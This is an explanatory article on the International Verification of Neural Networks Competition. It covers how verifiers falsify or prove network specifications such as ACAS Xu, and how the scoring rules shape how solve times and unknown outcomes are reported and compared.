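# Solve times of falsified and verified instances in neural network verification competitions

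## What does a neural network verification competition ask its tools to do?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to decide whether any permitted input makes a trained network break a stated rule about its behaviour. It can do this by finding such an input or by proving that none exists. Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in a yearly contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The results give each verifier's answer to each problem and the number of seconds it took, so readers can compare how often and how quickly verifiers find violations and proofs.

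### A network and a specification

The simplest networks in the competition are feed-forward networks with rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Numbers enter at an input layer and pass through a series of hidden layers to an output layer. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and adds a constant. If the result is positive the neuron passes it on, and otherwise it outputs 0. For a whole hidden layer this gives

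vᵢ = max(0, Wᵢvᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where vᵢ lists the values in layer i, the matrix Wᵢ holds the weights, the vector bᵢ holds the constants, and the maximum applies entry by entry. Training chooses W and b. Verification takes them as given and asks what the finished function can do.

A standard test case comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested their verifier on 45 networks from an early prototype of the system. Each network has five inputs: the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has six hidden layers, with 300 ReLU neurons in total, and five outputs that score five possible advisories. One advisory is "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can hold its course, and the other four are weaker or stronger turns to the left or right.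 According to the tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing specifications for neural networks, the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

A specification consists of a set of allowed inputs and a condition that the output must meet for all of them. One example is Property 3 of the ACAS Xu set, as given in the manual of the verification platform CAISAR. The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians of straight ahead. Its heading differs from the drone's by at least 3.10 radians, almost a half turn, so the two are flying at each other. The drone moves at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. A counterexample is an allowed input on which the network breaks the specification. Here it would be five numbers describing a head-on encounter in which the network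 advises the drone to carry on. The allowed inputs fill a five-dimensional box, so testing individual encounters cannot cover them all.

The numbers look different in the competition's files because, according to MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, the competition's copies of the networks need shifted and rescaled inputs and outputs. For example, Property 1 concerns a distant and much slower intruder. CAISAR's manual gives the intruder's distance as at least 55,947.691 feet, and Alberti (2021), in *Add ACAS XU property #1 in why3 syntax*, writes the same bound as an interval from 0.6 to 0.6798577687.

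Many other specifications in the competition concern local robustness, which asks whether small changes to one particular input can change the network's answer. Take an image x that a classifier N correctly assigns to class t. The specification requires that

N(x′) gives class t the highest score, for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest change to any single entry, so the condition lets every colour value of every pixel change by up to ε at once. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses small colour photographs with 3,072 such values each and sets ε to 1/255, a single step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

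Each problem in the competition is called an instance and consists of one network, one specification and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances that the organisers score together. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances, which cover properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and six further properties on one network each. In 2026, a verifier had 116 seconds for each instance.

### Falsified, verified, unknown

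A tool falsifies an instance by returning a counterexample, and verifies it by reporting that no counterexample exists. An instance is solved if it is either falsified or verified. Any other outcome counts as unknown, whether the tool ran out of time, crashed or gave up. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) uses "verified" more loosely, in a table headed "Num Instances Verified" that also counts falsified instances.

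The result files use "sat" for falsified and "unsat" for verified. These words come from general-purpose logic solvers, which look for values that satisfy a formula. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the competition's specification language, VNN-LIB, began as a subset of the language those solvers read. A VNN-LIB file therefore describes the counterexample, and "sat" means that one exists. A short example in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives a pair of bounds for each input variable X0, X1 and so on, then asserts that the output Y0 is at most Y1. For property 3, the file has to assert that "clear of conflict" has the lowest of the five scores, which is the behaviour the property forbids.

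In symbols, let φ be the set of allowed inputs and ψ the set of acceptable outputs. The designers of a network want N(x) to lie in ψ for every x in φ. The organisers' overview of the early editions, Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, turns this into a search problem:

∃x: x ∈ φ and N(x) ∉ ψ.

If some x satisfies this formula, the instance is sat and the property fails. If none does, the instance is unsat and the property holds.

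Most verifiers combine attacks, bound propagation, and branch and bound. An attack searches for a counterexample, either by sampling allowed inputs or by following the network's gradients towards a violation. Finding a counterexample falsifies the instance, but a failed attack proves nothing, because the search may have missed one. Bound propagation starts from the limits on the inputs and computes guaranteed limits on the outputs, layer by layer. If these limits rule out any violation, the tool can report the instance as verified, but they are often too loose to decide. Branch and bound then splits the instance into cases, for example by halving the range of an input, and works on them until it has proven every case or found a counterexample.

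The 2026 results give some idea of how much splitting helps. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs an attack, then tries bound propagation, and reports unknown if neither gives an answer. It solved 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, which placed first, second and third in the competition, also use branch and bound, and each solved all 186. They differ from SuperSimple in other ways too, so splitting may not account for the whole difference.

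### How the competition runs

The first edition, in 2020, was a friendly event with eight teams, five benchmarks and no winner. It followed a 2019 workshop that the VNN-COMP website lists as the groundwork for the series. Teams ran their tools on their own computers, which had 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory, so solve times were not meaningfully comparable between teams. In 2021 the organisers introduced common file formats, VNN-LIB for specifications and ONNX for networks, and began running every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines. In 2022 they automated the runs and added a standard format for counterexamples.

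The time limits come from the people who propose the benchmarks, who may be competitors or outsiders such as aerospace companies. Their main constraint is that the time limits within one benchmark may total at most six hours. The ACAS Xu limit follows from this, since six hours divided among 186 instances leaves just over 116 seconds each. Some of these instances originally took days to verify, and on some the original run never finished, so the limit reflects the organisers' available computing time more than the difficulty of the problems. The organisers do not seem to enforce the cap strictly, since Ladner and colleagues list two regular benchmarks above it, at 15.0 and 11.5 hours. Other proposers chose quite different limits, such as 20 seconds per instance in safeNLP, a benchmark on sentence classification, and 480 seconds in one on traffic signs. The number of instances a tool leaves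 unknown therefore depends partly on the proposer's time limit.

Competing teams vote on the proposals. Since 2024, a benchmark has entered the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and the extended track if at least one team but fewer than half do.

Each team supplies scripts that install and start its tool, along with settings that it may tune for each benchmark. To limit the advantage this gives, the organisers began asking benchmark proposers in 2021 for a way to generate new random instances, and made this compulsory in 2022. Brix and colleagues observe that many of the most successful tools offer a range of modes and that performance can vary significantly with the choice of mode. A competition solve time is therefore the time a tool needs after its developers have prepared it for that family of problems, and someone who runs the same tool on a new network may wait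 much longer. NeuralSAT's developers say that they tune nothing, while the team behind NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, tailors its approach to each benchmark.

In 2026, teams could choose among three Amazon machines of equal cost. Two have a graphics processor, with 8 or 32 virtual processor cores, and the third has 64 cores and no graphics processor. Ten tools ran on the larger graphics machine and three on the machine without a graphics processor. The machines may not be equally fast on every task, but their equal cost stops a team from winning by buying a bigger computer. The organisers also ran each tool on trivial networks to measure its start-up time, which ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT, and adjusted the time limits accordingly. Start-up time matters little for a proof that takes a minute, but it can be far longer than a search that finds a counterexample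 in a fraction of a second.

The 2026 edition took place in Lisbon in July. Its table of participants lists 13 tools from 11 teams, since Vanderbilt and Stony Brook University entered two each. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had 6 with 245. The time limits for a single tool over all 3,618 instances add up to 147.5 hours. The networks range from small controllers to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The number of instances per benchmark also varies widely. safeNLP has 1,080, almost a third of the regular track, while cersyve, a set of safety checks for control systems, has 12. The official ranking gives every benchmark equal weight, but a plain count over all instances depends heavily on safeNLP.

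### Three gaps between violations and proofs

Falsified and verified instances can differ in number, in solve time, and in how easily someone else can check the answer. Evidence for one difference is not evidence that another exists or is in the same direction.

On ACAS Xu, each of the three tools that solved the whole benchmark verified 139 instances and falsified 47. Assuming the verdicts are right, this ratio describes the benchmark and doesn't show whether violations are easier to find than proofs. Counts can help show that only when some instances remain unsolved, and even then someone has to work out whether the unsolved properties hold.

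In the 2026 run-time table, α,β-CROWN falsified ACAS Xu instance 96 in 0.27 seconds but took 12.9 seconds to verify instance 65. Twelve of the 13 tools found a valid counterexample to instance 96, while only five verified instance 65 within the time limit. This pair is extreme, though. α,β-CROWN verified instance 102 in 0.26 seconds, about as fast as it falsified instance 96, so a fair comparison of solve times has to use whole distributions.

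A counterexample to an ACAS Xu instance is five numbers, and anyone with the network can feed them in and look at the scores. The organisers do this for every counterexample, using one fixed version of a standard program for running networks, rather than relying on the output the tool reports. For a verified instance they receive only the verdict. Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory proofs for unsat answers as a longer-term goal. Until then, the competition depends on its tools being sound, meaning that they never report an instance as verified when a counterexample exists. A false "verified" is discovered only if another tool produces a valid counterexample to the same instance, or if the benchmark's designers built the instance to have a known answer.

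## How does a verifier look for a violation, and how for a proof?

Verifiers typically search for a counterexample first and attempt a proof only if the search fails. The search takes little compute, and a single counterexample is enough to falsify the instance. The solve time of a verified instance therefore usually includes the time spent on a failed search.

Let m(x) be the margin by which the network meets the output condition at input x. For local robustness, m(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The specification holds if m(x) > 0 for every allowed x, and any allowed x with m(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample. An attack looks for a counterexample by trying to push m(x) to zero or below, while a proof needs a positive lower bound on m over all allowed inputs.

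A network with one input and two hidden neurons is small enough to verify by hand. The input x lies between −1 and 1, the hidden neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the margin is

m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

At least one of the two neurons always outputs 0 and the other outputs |x|, so m(x) = 1.5 − |x|. Its smallest value is 0.5, at x = 1 and x = −1, so the specification holds. If the constant is 0.8 instead of 1.5, the specification fails, because m(1) = −0.2. A verifier has to reach these answers from the weights, without the shortcut through |x|.

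### Attacks

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random allowed input x₀ and repeats the step

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ − η · sign(∇m(xₖ))).

The gradient ∇m gives the direction in which the margin grows for each entry of the input. The attack moves every entry by the step size η in the opposite direction. Π then projects the result back into the allowed set. For a box, this means clipping each entry to its limits. After a fixed number of steps without success, the attack restarts from another random input.

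In the version with 0.8, suppose the attack starts at x = 0.3 with a step size of 0.3. The margin falls as x grows, so the attack moves to 0.6 and then to 0.9, where m = −0.1, which is a counterexample. A start at x = 0, the centre of the allowed range, would fail because software for computing gradients usually treats the slope of ReLU at 0 as 0, so the gradient vanishes and the attack never moves. Random restarts help with dead spots like this one, and with the more common case where the attack reaches a low point of m that is still above zero.

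Checking the result takes one run of the network on x = 0.9, no matter how the tool found that input. The check can also expose faults in a tool. Agate, an early-stage verifier that David Shriver entered in 2026, submitted invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute bug in the code that processed them. Shriver gives this as one reason for its poor result.

An attack needs one gradient computation for each step of each restart, however many unstable neurons the network has. On the version with 1.5, a successful descent ends at x = 1 or x = −1 with m = 0.5. This is the true minimum, but the attack can't guarantee that no lower point exists. SobolBox, a tool from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, reports "unsat" without such a guarantee. It evaluates the network at many evenly spread sample points, refines the most promising ones by numerical optimisation, and gives this verdict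 if the outputs it has found leave no room for a violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

Random sampling is cruder than PGD. In the version with 0.8, every x with |x| ≥ 0.8 is a counterexample, so counterexamples fill a fifth of the allowed range. Ten random samples would still miss them all about 11% of the time. For an image with thousands of pixel values, counterexamples can occupy a far smaller share of the allowed set, so following the gradient matters much more.

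### Bounds

A proof has to cover all allowed inputs at once. The simplest method replaces each number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it. If the values entering a layer lie between l and u, the weighted sums lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights, with zeros elsewhere, and W⁻ contains the negative ones. Applying ReLU to both ends of each interval then gives the interval for the neuron's output.

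In the example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie between 0 and 1, so interval bounds give m(x) ≥ 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is valid but doesn't prove the property, which requires a lower bound above zero. It is loose because it allows both neurons to output 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

This is known as the dependency problem. *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a network that has two inputs, x between 1 and 3 and y between 2 and 4. Its hidden neurons compute 2x + y and x + 2y, and its output is (x + 2y) − (2x + y). Calculating with intervals alone bounds the output between −5 and 7. If the verifier carries the formulas forward instead of the intervals, the output simplifies to y − x, which lies between −1 and 3.

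Carrying formulas forward is easy as long as they are linear, but ReLU is not. Let z be the input of a ReLU neuron and suppose the verifier has shown that z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron always outputs z, and if u ≤ 0 it always outputs 0. The neuron is unstable only if l < 0 < u. In that case the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l), with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1.

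The upper line connects the neuron's true outputs at the two ends of the range. The verifier can choose the slope a of the lower line, and a good choice can make the final bound much tighter. Replacing the neuron's function with these two lines is called a linear relaxation.

In the example both neurons are unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1. The upper lines are

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2.

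The two upper lines sum to 1, because x cancels, so m(x) ≥ 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 for every allowed x. The verifier has therefore proven the specification without splitting. The bound is exact here because the upper lines touch the true function at the ends of the range, where the margin is smallest. The relaxation is loosest at z = 0, where the upper line is too high by −lu/(u − l), which is 0.5 for each of the two neurons in the example. In a larger network the errors of many neurons add up and pass through later layers, so a relaxation that works on a small network may be far too loose on a deep one.

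With 0.8 in place of 1.5, the relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.2, which doesn't prove the property. A verifier can still use the relaxation to look for a counterexample by running the real network on an input that minimizes the relaxed margin. Here the relaxed margin is −0.2 at every x, so the verifier might try x = 1, which is a real counterexample, or x = 0, where the true margin is 0.8. A failed guess like x = 0 is called spurious, and it leaves the instance undecided.

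### Branch and bound

Branch and bound takes over when the bounds are inconclusive and no counterexample has turned up. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, set out the standard procedure as a loop over a queue, which at first contains only the whole instance:

1. Take a case from the queue and compute a lower bound on the margin for it.
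2. If the bound is positive, the case is closed.
3. Otherwise, run the network on the input that the bound computation suggests. If it is a real counterexample, stop and report the instance as falsified.
4. If it is spurious, choose an unstable neuron and add two new cases to the queue, one in which its input is at least 0 and one in which it is negative.

If the queue runs empty, every case is closed and the instance is verified.

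In each new case the chosen neuron is linear, so it needs no relaxation. In the example, suppose the verifier uses only interval bounds, which gave a lower bound of −0.5, and splits at x = 0. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. The same holds for x between −1 and 0 with the neurons swapped. One split therefore proves the property, as the linear relaxation did. With 0.8, the case from 0 to 1 has a lower bound of −0.2, reached at x = 1. Running the network there confirms the violation, and the verifier can stop without checking the other case.

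Zhang and colleagues also sketch a proof that the loop always ends with the right answer, given enough time. If it reports that the specification holds, the cases cover every possibility and each case's bound is valid. If it reports a violation, it has already checked the counterexample. The loop must stop because a network has finitely many neurons, and once a case has fixed all of them, the network is linear within that case and the bound is exact. Bound propagation alone lacks this completeness, as *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) points out.

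The difficulty is the number of cases, which can reach 2ⁿ with n unstable neurons. If all 300 ReLU neurons of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, the limit would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these combinations may be impossible. In the example, n is 2, which would allow four cases, but a single split at x = 0 settles both neurons. Many cases also close long before every neuron has a fixed sign. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, on networks with 512 to 6,756 ReLU neurons, more than half of the search trees had between 50 and 1,000 nodes. Some of those searches probably ran out of time, so the figures do not give the size of a finished proof.

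A verifier can also split an input's range instead of a neuron's. Zhang and colleagues note that the number of cases then grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which makes this impractical for images. It can work well for networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, which have five. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

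### Two pipelines from the 2026 competition

SuperSimple runs the attack and bound stages but does not branch. According to the report by Ladner and colleagues, it first runs PGD. If that fails, it computes bounds with CROWN, which uses linear relaxations, and then with α-CROWN, which also optimises the relaxation. On the small example, it should falsify the version with 0.8 in the attack stage and verify the version with 1.5 in the bound stage. It cannot decide an instance if PGD finds no counterexample and the relaxation is too loose to prove the property.

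NNV first evaluates the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs, which its developers call a simulation-guided search. If no sample violates the specification, it turns to reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every output the allowed inputs can produce. If that set contains no violation, NNV has verified the instance. It starts with a coarse approximation of the set, then tries a tighter one, and finally attempts an exact analysis where possible, stopping when it reaches a verdict or the time limit. The solve time of a proof that needs the exact analysis may therefore include a failed search and two failed approximations.

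This is the usual order, but the first reachability step may be any of the approximations or the exact method, depending on the size of the network and its input. For larger networks NNV also has a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique, so a "verified" result from that method is only a probabilistic guarantee, which is weaker than a proof that no counterexample exists.

Some tools start the proof before the attack finishes. Agate, for example, runs the two in parallel, although they may compete for the same graphics processor.

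### Does the order of the cases matter?

Branch and bound can stop at the first counterexample, so a lucky or well-informed choice of case can save most of the work on an unsafe instance. On a safe instance, it must close every case, because any open case might contain a violation. If the splits are the same, visiting the cases in a different order doesn't change the size of the tree there. A tree with k closed cases at its ends has 2k − 1 nodes, and a proof needs a bound for every one.

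A proof can be short, since the whole tree is a single node if the first bound is positive. A counterexample can also take a long time to find, because an attack can miss a tiny violating region and leave the verifier to work through many cases first. Reordering should still help with violations and leave proofs about as slow as before, and researchers have tested this.

Guo and colleagues applied the idea to the output classes in 2021. For a ten-class classifier, a local robustness instance divides into nine smaller instances, one for each wrong class. Their method, eager falsification, estimates which wrong class is most likely to outscore the correct one and checks that class first. If it finds a counterexample, it can skip the rest. They added the method to four existing verifiers and report speed-ups of up to 218 times for moderate perturbation sizes.

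A maximum like this doesn't show whether the time was saved on violations or on proofs. More telling are the run times in a paper from the previous year with an overlapping set of authors and essentially the same method. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels*, tested it with MIPVerify, a verifier that encodes the network as an optimisation problem with some yes-or-no variables. On 100 images of handwritten digits and a small network, they recorded these times:

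| Perturbation size | Images proven robust | Original time | Time with ordered classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 96 | 84.2 s | 2.2 s |
| 5 | 85 | 526.8 s | 348.1 s |
| 11 (largest) | 19 | 1,217.5 s | 1,210.8 s |

The saving was greatest where almost no images had a counterexample and nearly disappeared where most did, the reverse of what early stopping alone would produce. Wan and colleagues explain that the bounds they use to order the classes already rule out many of them, so the verifier never has to examine those. At the smallest perturbation, the gain must have come mostly from faster proofs. At larger perturbations, the bounds rule out fewer classes, so the ordering saves little.

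The more recent experiments leave the classes alone and change the order of the cases within branch and bound. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, built a verifier called ABONN. It gives each undecided case the score

λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min,

where K is the number of ReLU neurons, p is the lower bound on the margin, p_min is the lowest such bound, and λ is set to 0.5. A case scores highly if it is deep in the tree and its bound is still very negative. Depth counts because a deeper case contains fewer relaxed neurons, so a negative bound there is less likely to be a false alarm. ABONN mostly follows the high scores, but it adds a bonus for branches that it has rarely visited, in case the scores mislead it.

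Zhang and colleagues use the same score in Oliva, which has two variants. One always explores the case with the highest score. The other uses simulated annealing, making many random choices early on and fewer as the search continues. Both papers compare their tools with a baseline that has the same bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons but visits cases in the order they arise. The networks classify handwritten digits from MNIST or small photographs from CIFAR-10, and each instance has a time limit of 1,000 seconds.

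Split by verdict, the results on the networks with a reported comparison are as follows:

| Tool and network | Falsified instances | Verified instances |
|---|---|---|
| Oliva, CIFAR-10 base network | median speed-up about 2.5× | about the same as the baseline |
| Oliva, CIFAR-10 deep network | median speed-up about 3× | about the same as the baseline |
| ABONN, MNIST with two layers | less spread in run times, no speed-up figure | almost the same as the baseline |
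| ABONN, CIFAR-10 deep network | clearly faster, no speed-up figure | also faster |

Three of the four rows fit the prediction, and Fukuda and colleagues call the exception surprising. They suggest that visiting cases in a different order led their neuron-choosing rule to better splits, and they leave the question to future work. But in their algorithm as written, the choice of neuron depends only on the current case, so the order could not change the tree. Their explanation works only if the software also uses information from earlier cases.

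The headline speed-ups in both papers are maxima over individual instances and are much larger than these medians. Fukuda and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 15.2 times on MNIST and 24.7 times on CIFAR-10, and Zhang and colleagues report up to 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10. The median speed-up of Oliva is about 2.2 over all its instances and between 1.0 and 1.2 on the two MNIST networks.

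On the CIFAR-10 base network, the overall median speed-up is about 7, even though the median for falsified instances is only about 2.5 and verified ones hardly change. This is probably because the comparison by verdict covers only instances that both tools solved, while the overall figures also seem to include those on which the baseline ran out of time. Many of the largest speed-ups lie near the 1,000-second limit. On this network, the baseline solved 42 of 173 instances and the greedy variant of Oliva solved 154. If reordering doesn't help with proofs, most of the additional instances must be falsified ones, so 2.5 probably understates how much reordering helps with violations.

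An order that works well on average can still be slow on a particular instance. On one MNIST instance the greedy variant took about 50 times as long as the baseline, and on the larger MNIST network the annealing variant solved 53 instances while the baseline solved 65. ABONN solved 92 instances on one MNIST network and 57 on the other, while its baseline solved 95 and 59. Randomness can help when a fixed rule keeps searching in the wrong place. In one case ABONN found no counterexample even when Zhang and colleagues let it run past the time limit, but repeated runs of the annealing variant did find one. Repeated runs take more time in total, so a fair comparison would give both tools the same total time limit.

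Zhang and colleagues adjusted the perturbation size for each image until the baseline needed at least one split, which removed the instances that the first bound could settle. They mention an initial attack only for NeuralSAT, one of the other tools in their comparison. In a competition pipeline, an attack would run before any splitting and might already find many of the counterexamples that Oliva found. The experiments therefore measure how much a good search order improves on plain branch and bound, and the improvement could be smaller after a strong attack has failed.

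These ideas have since entered the competition in ACT, a tool by Guanqin Zhang and Yulei Sui of the University of New South Wales, who also worked on ABONN and Oliva. Its search draws on eager falsification, ABONN's tree search and Oliva's random choices. ACT placed tenth of 13 in 2026, but it entered only 14 of the 24 regular benchmarks, so its rank is weak evidence of whether the search order helped.

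## How are unknown outcomes scored and reported?

In the 2026 competition, a tool scored zero for an unknown outcome. According to Ladner and colleagues, it earned 10 points for a correct verdict, whether it verified or falsified the instance, and lost 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers counted a verdict as incorrect if the tool submitted an invalid counterexample, or if it reported an instance as verified and another tool found a valid counterexample. They gave no bonus for speed within the time limit.

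### From points to a ranking

For each benchmark, the organisers add up a tool's points s and convert the total into a score of

100 · s / s_best,

where s_best is the highest total that any tool reached on that benchmark. The final score is the sum of the benchmark scores.

An instance that no tool solves doesn't affect the benchmark scores. If the best tool on a benchmark of 60 instances solves only six, it still receives 100, and a tool that solves three receives 50. The scores alone therefore don't show whether the tools solved most of a benchmark or almost none of it.

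The points a tool loses for an unknown depend on the size of the benchmark. If the best tool solves every instance, another tool loses 8.3 of 100 possible points for each unknown on cersyve, which has 12 instances, but only 0.09 on safeNLP, which has 1,080. The penalty for an incorrect result is 15 times what a correct verdict earns, so a single error takes away 125 points on cersyve and 1.4 on safeNLP.

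Even on safeNLP, a large number of errors can be ruinous. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the instances there but drew 86 penalties, and ended with

963 · 10 − 86 · 150 = −3,270 points.

The verifier would have scored 9,630 points if it had reported unknown on those 86 instances. Even a program that reported unknown on 1,080 instances would have scored 0, which is higher than the verifier's actual score.

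How sure should a tool be before it gives a verdict? If p is the probability that the organisers will find the verdict incorrect, the expected gain is

10(1 − p) − 150p = 10 − 160p,

which is positive only if p is below 1/16, or 6.25%. Penalties fell on 8.2% of NeuralSAT's verdicts on safeNLP, so its total was negative.

This threshold applies only to errors that other tools expose. A wrong "verified" that no other tool refutes earns 10 points, the same as a correct one. If other tools find counterexamples for only half of the instances that a tool wrongly reports as verified, that tool could be wrong in 12.5% of its "verified" verdicts and still break even. This can benefit SobolBox, whose "unsat" verdicts are unsound.

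### How the rules have changed since 2021

The 2020 edition had no winner, so the history of the scoring starts a year later.

| Edition | Proof | Violation | Incorrect result | Time bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | 10, or 1 if random tests or a simple attack also found one | −100 | +2 for the fastest tool, +1 for the second |
| 2022 | 10 | 10 | −100 | +2 for the fastest tool, +1 for the second |
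| 2023 to 2026 | 10 | 10 | −150 | none |

Only one edition of the competition gave fewer points for violations that simple attacks could find. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) gives these violations 1 point, compared with 10 for a proof, so tools had to earn most of their points from proofs and from violations that were harder to find. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) gives 10 points for every valid counterexample, and later editions have kept this rule. Since then, an attack that succeeds within a second has earned as much as a proof that takes the whole time limit.

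Because falsified and verified instances earn equal points, a tool can do fairly well without proving anything. CGDTest, from the University of Waterloo and Borealis AI, uses gradient descent to look for violations, and its developers describe no method for proofs. It placed fifth of 11 tools in 2022, ahead of verifiers such as PeregriNN and Marabou. The comparison is not entirely fair, because CGDTest entered every benchmark while Marabou entered only five, and a tool earns nothing on a benchmark it skips.

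*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports that the penalty for a wrong verdict rose from 100 to 150 points in 2023. This lowered the break-even error rate from 1 in 11 verdicts to 1 in 16, which makes "unknown" the better answer in more cases. With the old penalty, NeuralSAT would have scored 1,030 points on safeNLP in 2026 instead of −3,270.

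The same edition dropped the time bonus. In 2021 and 2022, the organisers first subtracted each tool's start-up time, then treated every time below 1.0 seconds as 1.0 and any difference of up to 0.2 seconds as a tie. Two tools that found a counterexample in under a second therefore received the same bonus, and the bonus mostly separated tools on slower instances. Since 2023, a team has lost no points by letting an attack run for 20 seconds before it starts a proof, as long as the proof still finishes in time. Because the scoring no longer rewards finishing early, some proofs in recent editions could look slower than they need to be.

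In 2024, the organisers first stated in writing that a timeout, a runtime error or an "unknown" earns 0 points (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). Earlier lists of points omit these outcomes, so the addition probably only made the existing practice explicit. The 2025 rules give the same points. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) also considered an alternative scoring under which NNV and nnenum would have swapped fifth and sixth place.

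### Points in the software verification competition

The older Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP, compares tools that verify ordinary computer programs, mostly written in C. According to Beyer and Strejček's *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, it awards 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for a correctly found bug, and deducts 32 points for a wrong proof and 16 for a false alarm. These values have been in force since 2021.

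SV-COMP's penalty for a wrong verdict is 16 times the reward for a correct one, for both proofs and bugs, so a verifier breaks even when 1 in 17 of its verdicts is wrong, close to VNN-COMP's 1 in 16. However, each SV-COMP task comes with an expected result, so a wrong proof loses points even if no competitor finds the bug. In most categories a verifier must also supply a witness, a file that helps another program confirm the verdict. If no checker confirms a required witness, a correct answer scores zero, the same as an unknown.

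The ACAS Xu benchmark, with 139 verified and 47 falsified instances, illustrates how much the choice of point values matters. The table compares the scores of a tool that solves all 186 instances with those of a tool that only runs attacks and finds all 47 violations. The scores exclude time bonuses and are calculated as if SV-COMP's checkers confirmed every verdict.

| Rules | Points for all 186 | Points for the 47 violations | Attack-only tool as a share of the full score |
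|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-COMP 2026 | 1,860 | 470 | 25% |
| SV-COMP 2026 | 325 | 47 | 14% |
| VNN-COMP 2021, if simple attacks find all 47 | 1,437 | 47 | 3% |

The attack-only tool does the same work in each row, but it looks like a modest verifier or a nearly useless one depending on how many points the organisers give for a violation. These point values don't measure how much harder it is to prove a property than to find a violation, so a tool's score is poor evidence of that difference.

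SV-COMP also publishes one ranking that counts only reports of a violation and, since 2026, another that counts only reports that a program is correct. VNN-COMP adds both into a single score, so a reader who wants to compare proofs with violations needs the individual results.

Unsolved tasks also affect the overall scores differently, because SV-COMP divides a verifier's points in each category by the number of tasks in it, whereas VNN-COMP divides by the best tool's points. If the best verifier proves 6 of 60 correct programs, it gets a tenth of the possible score in SV-COMP but would get the full 100 in VNN-COMP. VNN-COMP's method gives teams a strong reason to work on benchmarks that are still almost unsolved, but its scores don't show how many instances remain unknown.

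### What an unknown can mean

Timeouts, crashes and early refusals all earn 0 points. A timeout means that the tool needs longer than the limit on that instance, but a refusal because of an unsupported operation is no evidence of how hard the instance is.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, counted these outcomes separately. They built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs that implement neural networks or parts of them, each with a property to check. They designed the programs so that the right answers were known in advance, and 450 of the properties hold. They ran eight general software verifiers on the set, with limits of 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program. The table shows the results for four of the verifiers and the total for all eight.

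| Verifier | Correct verdict | Incorrect verdict | Timeout | Out of memory | "Unknown" | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 894 | 0 |
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 340 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 539 | 211 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 754 | 1 | 106 | 3 |
| All eight | 793 | 225 | 2,704 | 1,059 | 1,361 | 1,154 |

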